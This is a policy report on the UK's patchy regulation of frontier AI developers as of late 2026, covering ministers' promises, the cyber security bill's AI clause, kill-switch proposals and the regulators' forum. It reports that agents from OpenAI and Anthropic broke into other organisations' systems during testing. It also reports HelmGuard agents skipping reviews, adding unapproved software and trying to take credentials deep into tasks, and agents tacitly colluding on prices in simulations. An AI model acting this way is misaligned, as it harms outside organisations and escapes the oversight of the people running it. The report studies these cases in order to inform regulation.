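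The table shows what UK authorities could do at each stage when these incidents happened, assuming UK law applied to the company.

| Stage | Duty an authority could enforce | Right to information | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | ICO: lawful use of personal data | ICO, about personal data; CMA, for its competition and digital markets work | ICO, for unlawful use of personal data |
| Testing and internal deployment | Police: ban on knowingly unauthorised access to computers; ICO: lawful use of personal data; arguably HSE: protection of the public from work in Britain | Police, usually with a warrant or court order; ICO and HSE, within their subjects; AISI, only by agreement | ICO, for unlawful use of personal data; arguably HSE, for a risk of serious injury |
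| Release | MHRA: rules for products with a medical purpose; CMA: ban on misleading consumers | MHRA and CMA, within their subjects; AISI, only by agreement | MHRA, for an unsafe medical device; no clear power over a general-purpose model |
| Use | FCA, ICO, MHRA, Ofcom, CMA and EHRC: the rules in their own fields | The same regulators, mainly from the companies they regulate | Several of these regulators, for a particular product or service, sometimes through a court |

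Ministers can fairly say that some law applies at every stage. But no authority had a clear duty to check that OpenAI or Anthropic had isolated its tests, and neither company had a general duty to tell a UK authority when the isolation failed. In OpenAI's case, the public first heard about the attack from the victim.

The incidents mainly support a duty to contain dangerous models and report failures quickly, not everything that the critics want. A power to block releases would probably not have prevented them, because they happened during testing. AISI had examined Mythos 5 before its launch in June, but examining a model does not show whether the company tests its models safely. The incidents also have little bearing on whether one rule for developers is cheaper than many for deployers. A British authority could enforce a duty to contain models and report failures more easily at Google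 DeepMind's offices in London than at a laboratory in California.

AISI's own test runs complicate the case for putting that duty on developers alone. The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, but AISI is part of the UK government, so a law that bound only developers would not have applied to it. A rule for anyone who tests a model's hacking ability would cover both companies and officials. It would also be close to the kind of rule Narayan favours, since it would deal with one activity and one harm.

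## What ministers have promised and done

Ministers from both main parties have argued since 2024 for binding rules on frontier AI developers. By early December 2026 no such rules were in force. Ministers had come closest with a clause on AI agents, which they added late to a cyber security bill.

### The Conservative case for rules later

In February 2024, the UK government admitted that regulators could struggle to enforce existing law against frontier developers. It also made a case for "targeted binding requirements" to make those companies accountable for the safety of their models. Sector regulators would continue to deal with the organisations that used the models.

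Ministers set no date for legislation. They expected every country to need it eventually, but they thought a law passed before anyone properly understood the risks would deprive Britain of some of the benefits of AI and make it slower to adapt to new dangers. They said they would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do", but did not explain what would make them confident, so nobody outside government could tell how close they were. The Conservatives lost the general election that July without having introduced a bill.

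### Labour's manifesto and the missing bill

In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, told the BBC that a Labour government would replace the voluntary code for AI companies with a statutory one, according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*. Companies would have to tell the government when they planned to develop AI above a certain level of capability, test it for safety with independent oversight, and give it the results.

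Labour's manifesto later that year kept the principle but not the detail, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). In the King's Speech in July 2024, which set out the new government's plans for the parliamentary session, ministers said they would seek to legislate for these developers, but they did not include an AI bill in the accompanying list of bills. The list did include a cyber security bill, which reached Parliament nearly sixteen months later.

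In January 2025 ministers promised a consultation on binding rules and a statutory footing for AISI. A statutory footing would have set out AISI's existence and functions in an Act of Parliament, making AISI harder for a later government to abolish. It would not have let AISI demand a model from a developer unless Parliament added that power.

No bill followed. Newspapers reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying a bill to align with the new Trump administration, which opposed strict rules on AI. By that summer Kyle, now technology secretary, wanted a broader bill in the next session that would also cover copyright. Including copyright probably made agreement harder, because it tied rules for a handful of developers to a dispute between the technology and creative industries.

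In December 2025 the LabourList article calling for a ban on developing AI that surpasses human intelligence attributed the delay to "competing priorities". That month, more than 100 parliamentarians called for tighter regulation in a campaign run by the pressure group Control AI. The science and technology department replied that AI was already regulated and that its framework could keep up with the technology, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, was more worried about teenagers using chatbots and had ordered a review of gaps in the Online Safety Act.

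In its reply, the department changed its argument. In 2024 both parties thought existing law was not enough for developers of the most capable models, but by the end of 2025 ministers were citing existing law as a reason not to hurry. Narayan made much the same argument to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. He also saw no case yet for changing AISI's design, which left little of the January 2025 promise in place.

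### A power to act later

The King's Speech in May 2026 opened a new session of Parliament. Ministers brought back the unfinished cyber security bill that month but did not follow it with an AI bill.

Kendall's concern about chatbots did lead to legislation. According to de Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*, the House of Lords backed a government amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill in March 2026 that let ministers change the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. Ministers would have to consult first, and both Houses would have to approve the regulations. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, said the power was deliberately broad because there was no stable technical line between kinds of chatbot.

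Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on online safety, objected that the amendment "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection". By mid-October, ministers had apparently still not used the power to extend the rules to the remaining chatbots.

### New ministers and a new home for AI

Andy Burnham replaced Sir Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. The science and technology department, which had written the white paper, no longer exists, according to Mondaq. Narayan, the minister in charge of AI policy, now sits in Cabinet and works in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government. But the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has taken over the cyber security bill, the only bill that might bind developers. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister.

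In August, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Narayan said that regulation remained possible, without committing the government to anything. By early September, ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

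Ministers were more cautious about joining other countries. More than 20 governments, including those of Germany, Canada and Ireland, had backed a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. The UK had not signed it by September, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, and neither had the United States or China.

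Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, urged Burnham to sign. He thought the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly because AISI had special access to American models. Losing that access was a reasonable worry, since American officials were asking developers that month to hold models back from AISI, though ministers had other things to lose by annoying the White House. Burnham told reporters he was looking for a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and embracing AI without further safeguards.

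The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its call for a comprehensive AI bill on 14 September. Governments normally answer such reports within two months, but ministers do not appear to have published a reply by early December.

### Whom the cyber security bill covers

The UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* changes 2018 regulations that protect the computer systems behind essential services, such as electricity, drinking water and the NHS. It had its first reading on 12 November 2025, before most of the events that made AI agents a political issue.

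The 2018 regulations mainly cover operators of essential services (including energy, transport, health and water companies) and providers of certain digital services (online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing). Both groups must manage the risks to their systems and report serious incidents.

The Bill adds large data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and businesses that control large amounts of electricity demand. Regulators would also be able to designate critical suppliers, which are companies whose failure could disrupt an essential service. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* also lists stronger powers for regulators and wider duties to report incidents.

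A company does not fall into any of these categories just by developing a frontier model. A developer with a large data centre in Britain would have duties for the data centre, and one that sold a model to electricity companies might in time become a critical supplier. In both cases the developer's duty would be to protect computer systems that an essential service needs. As with critical third parties in finance, this is very different from checking whether a model could help someone attack a hospital.

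UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment by Baroness Kidron and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones that would add "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the Bill covers. The peers wanted to find out whether ministers thought the existing wording already included large language models and AI agents. If the amendment had passed, a developer offering its model online would have had to manage the security risks to its systems and report serious incidents.

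### Attempts to give AISI a legal role

Several amendments to the Bill would have given AISI legal functions for the first time:

- Lord Tarassenko's would have required digital service providers that rely on AI to follow guidance from AISI, as well as from the data protection regulator, on protecting their systems.
- Baroness Kidron's would have brought in small digital companies, which are normally exempt, if AISI or the data protection regulator found that they posed a risk out of proportion to their size.
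- Baroness Harding's would have let AISI ask a digital service provider for a further report while it was still dealing with an incident.

Tarassenko tabled three amendments on AISI's powers and cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason. His proposal on guidance would mostly have affected companies that use AI, which shows that a bill about essential services is poorly suited to the problem he had in mind. A cloud company could follow AISI's advice on choosing and isolating a model without AISI seeing how the developer had trained it. None of the proposals listed above would have let AISI demand a model before release.

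Peers proposed the amendments to the Bill in Grand Committee, where members do not vote and a single objection blocks a change. Peers usually propose amendments there to get an answer from a minister. The prime minister's office did not mention a statutory role for AISI when it summarised the Bill on 1 December.

Lord Birt proposed a single regulator, an Office for Cyber Resilience, to replace the present system of twelve sectors. It could recommend extending regulation to more of the economy as threats emerged. The government rejected a single regulator, as it had for AI in the white paper.

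Ministers had tabled 64 amendments of their own. One group would create a regime for high-risk technology vendors. Lord Holmes, who had proposed 48 amendments, said the regime could force companies to get security clearance from the Cabinet Office before signing some technology contracts. If those included contracts for AI models, officials could keep a model out of a power station, but they would have no say in how its developer built or released it.

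### Switching off a dangerous system

In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that eleven MPs supported the amendment and that the government had not endorsed it.

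Data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it. Ministers would have given them as much notice as possible, and the operators could have challenged the decision in the High Court. After a shutdown, they would have had to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before restarting.

Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords in September. According to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, he called them a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it damaged critical infrastructure. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the idea but said the UK also needed to rely less on foreign technology companies.

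Such a power would work best against someone misusing a British data centre. It could not stop a model running on computers in Virginia, even if the model was attacking a target in London. Ministers could perhaps order British companies to cut off a foreign service, but that would protect only the organisations that had been using it. The power would also not cover how developers train or test their models, so it would matter only once something had gone badly wrong.

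### The October package

Narayan (2026) set out what the government would do about increasingly powerful AI in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October. Narayan confirmed that AISI was again testing the latest models, and wrote that the government needed its own experts because it could not depend on developers alone to judge and control the dangers.

Most of the package concerned the government's own defences. Two pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and fix 1,352 security flaws in 548 collections of government code across 18 departments. Narayan announced that the government would urgently extend this work. Officials would also plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, including how to contain the harm and find out what went wrong.

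He promised to explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help people verify developers' claims about their models. For example, tamper-resistant equipment in a data centre might confirm how much computing power a company had used for a training run. If it worked, regulators could rely less on developers' own accounts. The statement did not require any developer to install such equipment.

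Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen the cyber security bill. It would look at ways to identify and report near misses, and to learn from incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) shows that a Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, had raised a related point in February. He wanted incident reports to state whether an AI system had failed in a way new to the sector, even if somebody had prevented the damage.

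The objection that the package put no obligation on developers is accurate. Every promise in the statement is about something the government itself would do, consider or explore. The only responsibility Narayan placed on companies was that every business should protect itself from attack. Ministers could, however, start most of the promised work without waiting for Parliament, and fixing flaws in government code helps whether an attacker uses a frontier model or an older one. But nothing in the package could stop a developer from releasing a model that AISI considered dangerous.

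### The clause on AI agents

The government tabled its amendment to the cyber security bill a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment would help the government understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult industry and set the details through secondary legislation, meaning regulations they make under an Act.

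The clause's reach is disputed. Smith argued on 24 October that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. She said the Bill could cover a developer if an energy company or data centre used its model, even if anyone could download and adapt that model.

Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes the clause more narrowly, saying it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Both descriptions could be right, because gathering information about an incident might involve inspecting a company and testing its model. But the power would let officials examine a model before release only if they can use it without waiting for an incident.

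In a Commons debate, Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her. Developers and their customers will probably have to wait for the regulations to find out what it covers. As with chatbots, ministers seem to have asked Parliament for a broad power before deciding how to use it.

Smith also warned that regulation could delay British access to new models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures are a reason to design the rules carefully. But the delays happened before the clause had become law, so they cannot show what effect it would have. Other laws or commercial decisions may explain some of them.

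Miller, who works at the technology company HelmGuard, thinks the clause does too little. HelmGuard found its own AI agents changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and adding unapproved software. One tried to fetch secret credentials from HelmGuard's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. Many of these actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where a person would have been unlikely to notice them. Because no incident resulted, the Bill would leave HelmGuard to decide whether to report them.

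The Bill covers some near misses. As it stood in August, it would have required data centres to report incidents that "could have had" a significant impact as well as those that did. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed removing those words. But this duty would not apply to a company like HelmGuard or to a developer that rents its computers from someone else, because neither is a data centre.

### How far the Bill has got

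The Bill passed its final stage in the Commons on 16 June 2026, and peers examined it in committee in September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Smith expected the only real debate on the AI clause to take place on 26 October. The Lords added the clause to the Bill, which apparently returned to the Commons in late November for MPs to consider the changes. Both Houses must agree on the text before it can become law.

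That had not happened by 1 December, when the prime minister's office said the government "will pass" the Bill. It also announced another amendment, committing ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services. One of the largest of those services had just been attacked, which made it embarrassing that the rules did not cover them.

### The prime minister's warning

On Friday 27 November someone attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Officials took down some online services as a precaution. The following Monday Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees, that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools. Payments continued, and there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI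 could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

Burnham also told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, and the increase may partly reflect greater awareness. Nobody had established who attacked the department. The attack is good evidence that the government needs better defences, but weaker evidence for rules on frontier developers, since the attackers may have used a model that anyone can download.

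Burnham's more direct argument for action came from AISI, which wrote to him on 29 November, as Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports. He read parts of the letter to the committee. AISI told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. AISI said it was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. It believed that AI's capabilities could, on the current course, advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

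ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports some of the measurements behind this concern. By February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling in under five months rather than eight, and models released since then were improving faster still. These figures measure hacking skill, not the ability to build a better model, so they support the claim about speed more than the claim about self-improvement.

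In 2024 ministers said they would legislate once they understood the risks well enough. AISI acknowledges in its letter that the risks are still uncertain. But if AISI is right about the pace of AI development, waiting until the risks are clear could leave Parliament too little time to pass a law.

### Four guardrails

Burnham proposed an international agreement based on four "guardrails", listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, but did not announce a law that would make them accept it. IBTimes UK describes one of the guardrails as "requiring developers" to be open about risks, which is stronger than the government's wording.

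The table compares what Burnham wants with what UK law required of developers in early December 2026.

| Guardrail | What Burnham wants | What UK law required |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | No general duty on developers to keep a model under control |
| Openness | Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | No general duty to report AI incidents; separate duties for some breaches of personal data |
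| Independent checks | Outside experts can check how developers manage risks | AISI tests unreleased models only by agreement; regulators can demand information within their own subjects |
| Public benefit | AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Rules on particular products and uses, but no general duty to prevent misuse |

The government also took steps that did not depend on other countries. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. As prime minister, he could use it to settle disputes between the departments that share the AI brief, and to get an AI bill into the government's programme if he wanted one. He admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in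 the Cabinet, but said he was now extremely relieved that he had.

### The Manchester Compact

The UK takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

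A compact of this kind would have advantages over a British law, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and both countries belong to the G20. A developer facing the same rules in all its main markets would have less reason to hold a model back from Britain. But G20 leaders normally make political commitments rather than treaties, so Parliament would still have to turn the compact into duties that a regulator or court could enforce.

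Getting agreement on the compact will also be hard. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's position with that of President Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails and prioritised winning the AI race with China. The compact needs American support more than any other country's, because American officials have already shown they can restrict access to American models.

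Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed Burnham's plan. He agreed that people must stay in control of AI and said the principle "needs real mechanisms behind it", according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). The prime minister was asking developers to cooperate, but Amodei had called for legislation in an essay that month, proposing principles that included risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators. But his support does not bind Anthropic, which had launched Mythos 5.1 in September without giving AISI access.

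Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactics, told ITPro that developers were unlikely to let outsiders see how they built their models unless they had to. He suggested making transparency a condition of operating in the UK. Parliament could impose that condition without waiting for the G20, but it would have to decide how much of Britain's access to new models it was willing to risk.

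The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* gathered reactions on 2 December. The Financial Times wrote that AI was largely peripheral for Burnham when he took office in July and that he has had to learn quickly since. Also on 2 December, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack made their first unusable.

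## How the regulators and their joint forum have answered

Ministers often say that existing regulators cover AI. On 4 February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned the ICO, Ofcom and the EHRC. All three seemed fairly comfortable with their powers over companies that use AI, though the EHRC said it could not afford to use its powers fully. They said much less about companies that train general-purpose models.

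### The hearing in February

Lord Alton, who chairs the committee, asked whether any harms fell outside all three remits. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said that nothing immediately came to mind, particularly because the ICO and the EHRC cover the whole economy. Later in the hearing he gave an example himself, legal misinformation aimed at adults. Parliament chose not to put this in Ofcom's remit, and Breeze knew of no other UK body that regulated it. Ofcom can, however, make online services act on false information if spreading it is a crime, as it can be when a foreign state interferes in an election.

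He also described a limit that matters more for frontier developers. He said Ofcom's work with AISI was useful because "we do not have powers into that upstream layer", meaning the models that companies build their services on.

William Malcolm of the ICO was more confident. When Juliet Campbell, a Labour MP, asked whether regulators' powers were sufficient to prevent AI from harming human rights and equality, he answered that the ICO's were. He said it could intervene on accountability and transparency to the public, for example. He also thought that working with developers before they finished a product was one of the most effective things the ICO did. However, the ICO's powers are limited to personal data. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* notes that none of the three regulators can refuse a new AI product in advance.

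Lord Alton asked whether a treaty might help. The UK had signed but not yet ratified a convention on AI drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. All three witnesses thought ratification would add little or nothing to their powers. Breeze understood that the convention would leave each government a good deal of freedom in how to apply it.

### Money and staff

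Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC saw funding as the biggest problem. The commission's budget was set at £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal functions. The budget has not changed since, although the commission has taken on extra work such as gender pay gap reporting. Stephenson described this as a 35% cut over ten years and expected only a small rise in the coming year. Ministers had said they would discuss regulators' future needs with them before the spending review, but she said they had not done so with the EHRC.

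She gave an example of what the money pays for. An Uber Eats driver could not log on to work because the company's facial recognition software, which was less accurate for black faces, did not recognise him. He could not have afforded to go to court without the commission's support. The EHRC has the legal power to back many more such cases, but each one is expensive.

The commission also struggles with routine administrative work. More than 50,000 people responded to its consultation on a new code of practice, compared with about 500 for an earlier draft. Staff used AI to group the responses by theme, which Stephenson said would otherwise have taken several years or cost several hundred thousand pounds.

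Ofcom is better resourced. Breeze said it had about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, though it also has to regulate an estimated 150,000 online services. He was more worried about how fast AI products change. Malcolm said the ICO could always do more with more money, but that its job was to focus where it could have the most effect.

More money would make the existing system work better without extending it to new subjects. With more funding, the EHRC could support more people like the driver, or examine more of the data behind systems that seem to discriminate. It still could not make a developer test whether a model helps people build weapons. The extra regulation that Stephenson thought might be needed also concerned uses of AI, such as in social security and criminal justice. She mentioned HMRC's attempt to catch people who had left the country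 but still claimed child benefit, and said that in 63% of the cases the person had not left permanently.

### Views on a single AI regulator

The committee had received a lot of evidence in favour of a specialist AI regulator, and asked the witnesses what they thought. Breeze said it depended on what AI most resembled. Countries usually leave a general-purpose technology such as electricity to regulators in the sectors it affects most, rather than regulating it directly. If AI is more like pharmaceuticals, it may need its own regulator. He did not say which comparison he preferred.

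If Parliament did create a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate anything within Ofcom's expertise. Somebody would then have to decide who dealt with products that fell between regulators, such as Breeze's example of a chatbot that might be either a companion or a therapist.

Stephenson pointed out that different kinds of AI, such as facial recognition cameras and general-purpose models like ChatGPT, raise different problems, and that existing regulators were already working on both. She wanted the government to fund those regulators properly first, including for joint work, and to respond quickly when they found gaps. Malcolm did not give an opinion at the hearing on having a single regulator.

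Breeze described how Ofcom would like a coordinating body to behave if one existed, and Stephenson argued for better funding. Neither asked for a new body or ruled one out, so Computer Weekly went further than they did when it reported that the regulators favoured a coordinating body over a single "super-regulator". Regulators have an interest in keeping their own responsibilities, so their preference for delegation is not neutral, but they know their sectors better than a new body would.

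The answers from the regulators and their joint forum leave open who would handle a model before anyone has decided what to use it for. A coordinating body could refer a therapy chatbot to the MHRA or a search tool to Ofcom, but it would have no regulator to refer such a model to.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

The CMA, the FCA and the Bank of England did not give evidence that day. One of their concerns is that many businesses may come to rely on the same few AI companies. When the Bank and the FCA surveyed financial firms in 2024, three suppliers accounted for 44% of the outside model providers the firms named. The two authorities plan another survey this year and jointly chair a group of industry representatives that studies the risks and benefits of AI in finance.

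The CMA, the FCA and the other two members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum published *The Future of Agentic AI* in March 2026. The regulators warned that a business might build its daily work so closely around one company's agents that it could no longer easily switch to another's. They also thought one or a few companies could come to dominate the market, partly because those that already hold a lot of data about their customers can offer more personalised services.

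The CMA sees the greatest danger where an already powerful company builds agents into its own platform. Such a company might stop rivals' products from connecting to the platform, make switching needlessly expensive or sell its agent only as part of a bundle. The regulators suggested that common technical standards could help by letting customers move their data and combine tools from different companies. Agents might also make markets more competitive, for example by comparing hotel rooms across several booking sites.

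Easier switching would put some pressure on developers to fix their models, because they have more reason to act on a bank's complaints if the bank can leave within a month. But this pressure comes from customers, and the people most at risk from a dangerous model may not be customers. A hospital hit by a cyberattack, for example, has no contract to cancel with the company whose model the attacker used.

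The FCA has no rules specific to AI. It expects the firms it regulates to meet its existing standards whichever technology they use. These standards include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA's Mills Review is looking at how more advanced and autonomous AI could change retail finance from 2030 onwards, and was due to report to the FCA's board in the summer of 2026.

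### A forum without powers

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom launched the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in July 2020, and the FCA became a full member in April 2021. Under its terms of reference, the forum is not a statutory or incorporated entity. Its launch document, *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, adds that it is "not a decision-making body". It cannot fine anyone, demand documents, or give its members formal advice or direction. Each regulator remains accountable for its own work.

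The DRCF is also small. According to its *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025), a core team of 16 people ran it that year, staff from the four regulators worked on joint projects, and Ofcom provided much of the office support.

The forum can save its members money and answer questions that none of them could answer alone. It estimated that joint research on AI had probably saved each regulator £200,000. The research included a survey of 4,000 consumers, 70% of whom wanted developers to do more to stop AI tools from creating harmful content.

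Two of the forum's members, the ICO and the CMA, have also addressed developers of general-purpose models directly. In March 2025 they published a joint article on foundation models, in which they said that their rules allowed developers to offer either open or closed access to a model. This would have helped a developer worried that one regulator would encourage openness while the other punished it. But the two regulators were speaking about data protection, competition and consumer law, and neither is responsible for deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

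### The AI and Digital Hub

The forum's most ambitious joint effort was a year-long, government-funded advice service that opened in April 2024. A company with an innovative digital product could describe it and get a single free answer covering the rules of several regulators. The product had to offer some public benefit and raise questions for at least two of the forum's four regulators.

The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports that the Hub received 30 applications, gave full answers to nine organisations and partly helped another 11. The Hub also published eight anonymous case studies so that other companies could use the advice. The project cost £1,269,248, including setup and advertising, or about £63,000 for each organisation helped.

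Companies that used the Hub said it had helped them understand the rules better and saved them time and money. One said it would otherwise have launched in the UK without knowing what regulations existed. Another made the UK a priority market after getting the Hub's advice.

The Hub's main weakness was speed. It aimed to answer within eight weeks, but accepted applications took 93 to 169 days, up to three times as long as planned. Applicants often needed help to work out what to ask, and some of the regulators' guidance was still unfinished. Every regulator involved also had to approve each answer, and they differed in how much legal risk they would accept. An independent evaluation recommended keeping the service and expanding it modestly. The DRCF has since moved towards working on one topic at a time through its *Thematic Innovation Hub*, which planned meetings with industry on AI agents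 in London and Edinburgh in February 2026.

The Hub mostly helped small companies that wanted to obey the law but did not know what it required. Frontier developers can afford lawyers to advise them on this. The Hub's advice was also informal and non-binding, so it could explain existing duties but not impose new ones.

### Fairness

The DRCF has also tried to work out what its members mean by fairness. It published a blog post on the subject in April 2024 and ran a one-off project involving the EHRC. The word has a different legal meaning for each regulator. The ICO asks whether a company handles people's data fairly, and the FCA asks whether a financial firm's customers get good outcomes. The CMA looks for unfair contract terms and misleading sales practices, while discrimination is mainly the EHRC's responsibility.

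A lender could satisfy one of these tests and fail another, for example by explaining clearly how it uses applicants' data but selling them unsuitable loans. If the regulators explain how their tests fit together, the lender can check its system once against all of them. The developer of the lender's model benefits less directly. Its customers may ask more precise questions about bias, but it has no new duty to answer them.

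### Agents and responsibility along the supply chain

The DRCF gives its fullest account of who should be responsible when several companies contribute to one AI system in its paper on agents. The DRCF's four members agree that existing law applies to agents, and that a company remains responsible for obeying the law however independently its agents act.

They illustrate this with an imaginary UK retailer whose AI assistant recommends products, arranges deliveries and gives refunds. All four could have an interest in it:

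- The ICO would look at how the assistant uses customers' data, and at any important decisions it makes about them without human involvement.
- The FCA's rules could apply if the assistant recommended store credit or insurance.
- Ofcom might have to treat the assistant as a search service if it gathered information from several websites.
- The CMA could act if the assistant misled customers about refunds or coordinated prices with competitors.

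In this example the duties fall on the retailer, as the company that provides the assistant. The regulators mention other connected businesses, including payment processors, credit reference agencies, insurers and couriers, but not the developer of the underlying model.

The DRCF comes closer to addressing the developer's role elsewhere in the paper, when it discusses the "many hands problem". So many companies help to make and run an AI system that each can blame the others when it fails. The DRCF suggests that model providers may build the basic tools for monitoring a system, recording what it does and shutting it down in an emergency. Companies that build products on the model could adapt those tools, and deployers could supervise the product in use and report problems. This division of work is sensible, but it only describes what each company might do, and no regulator has ordered model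 providers to build a shutdown tool.

Companies and other organisations that responded to the DRCF's consultation asked regulators to consider the responsibilities of companies that develop models and agents, including for fraud. Several proposed that regulators require firms to manage risks along the whole supply chain, for instance by checking the components they buy and how a fault in one might spread. Some industry respondents thought it impractical to monitor every step that agents take and preferred regulators to focus on results. The DRCF reported these views without deciding between them, and said that the paper did not indicate any member's policy.

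According to the paper, researchers have seen agents built on language models settle on prices above the competitive level in simulated markets, without being told to collude. No one has yet shown this in a real market. If it did happen, the CMA could investigate the retailers whose agents set the prices. But the developer's position matters too, because the tendency might come from a model that all the retailers used and could not correct themselves.

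It may also be hard to tell which company made a decision. Malcolm told the committee that with agents it was often unclear where in the supply chain a decision was made, or even whether it was made in the UK.

Two weeks after the paper came out, MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) summarised a DRCF blog post as saying that the challenges were outpacing existing oversight. In the paper, the regulators had said existing frameworks could adapt. Both statements can be true if the law covers agents but regulators have trouble enforcing it.

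### What coordination can add

Coordination would help with a fault that appears in several sectors. In the earlier example, a model missed late corrections in three companies' products. If the FCA and Ofcom compared their cases, they might notice that the bank and the chatbot company used the same model. They could then bring in the ICO, which has the broadest reach of the four regulators. Because the bank had relied on an out-of-date salary, the ICO might be able to ask the developer about the accuracy of personal data.

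Coordination between the regulators would be better than three separate investigations, but only if the fault involves something that one of them already covers. A model's ability to help someone make a nerve agent may involve no personal data, financial service, regulated online service or breach of competition or consumer law. If none of the four regulators has the power to act, working together does not give them that power, and none of them can use its existing powers for another purpose.

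Regulators also need legal permission to share some of the information that companies give them. Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, told MPs and peers that better legal routes for sharing information, together with compulsory audits, would stop large technology companies from playing one regulator off against another. Parliament would have to legislate for both, and for any power to demand a model before release. The DRCF could help argue for such a power, and its 2026/27 workplan includes a review of regulatory measures for managing AI risks.

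The regulators' links with AISI have a similar limit. Malcolm said the forum had regular conversations with AISI, and Ofcom also deals with AISI directly. If AISI warned Ofcom that an image generator had weak safeguards, Ofcom could check whether any social network it regulates was using that generator and make the network deal with the risk. But neither Ofcom nor AISI could make the developer fix the generator.

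### Regulators outside the forum

Computer Weekly counts at least 13 UK regulators with responsibilities that involve AI, and four of them belong to the forum. The EHRC, the MHRA, the Health and Safety Executive and the Prudential Regulation Authority are not members. The forum can invite non-members to join particular projects, as it did with the EHRC on fairness.

Breeze thought four members was "about right", because a larger group is harder to coordinate, though he said the forum would take on more if it saw a gap. The Hub's experience partly supports him, since its four regulators needed months to agree on an answer. But in the example of the faulty model, the regulator that knew about the missed blood clot would be the MHRA, which is not a member. The forum could invite it to a joint project only after somebody had realised that the hospital and the bank had the same problem.

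## Proposed duties and powers, and the rules abroad

Coordination between regulators leaves general-purpose models without a regulator of their own. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed creating one. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

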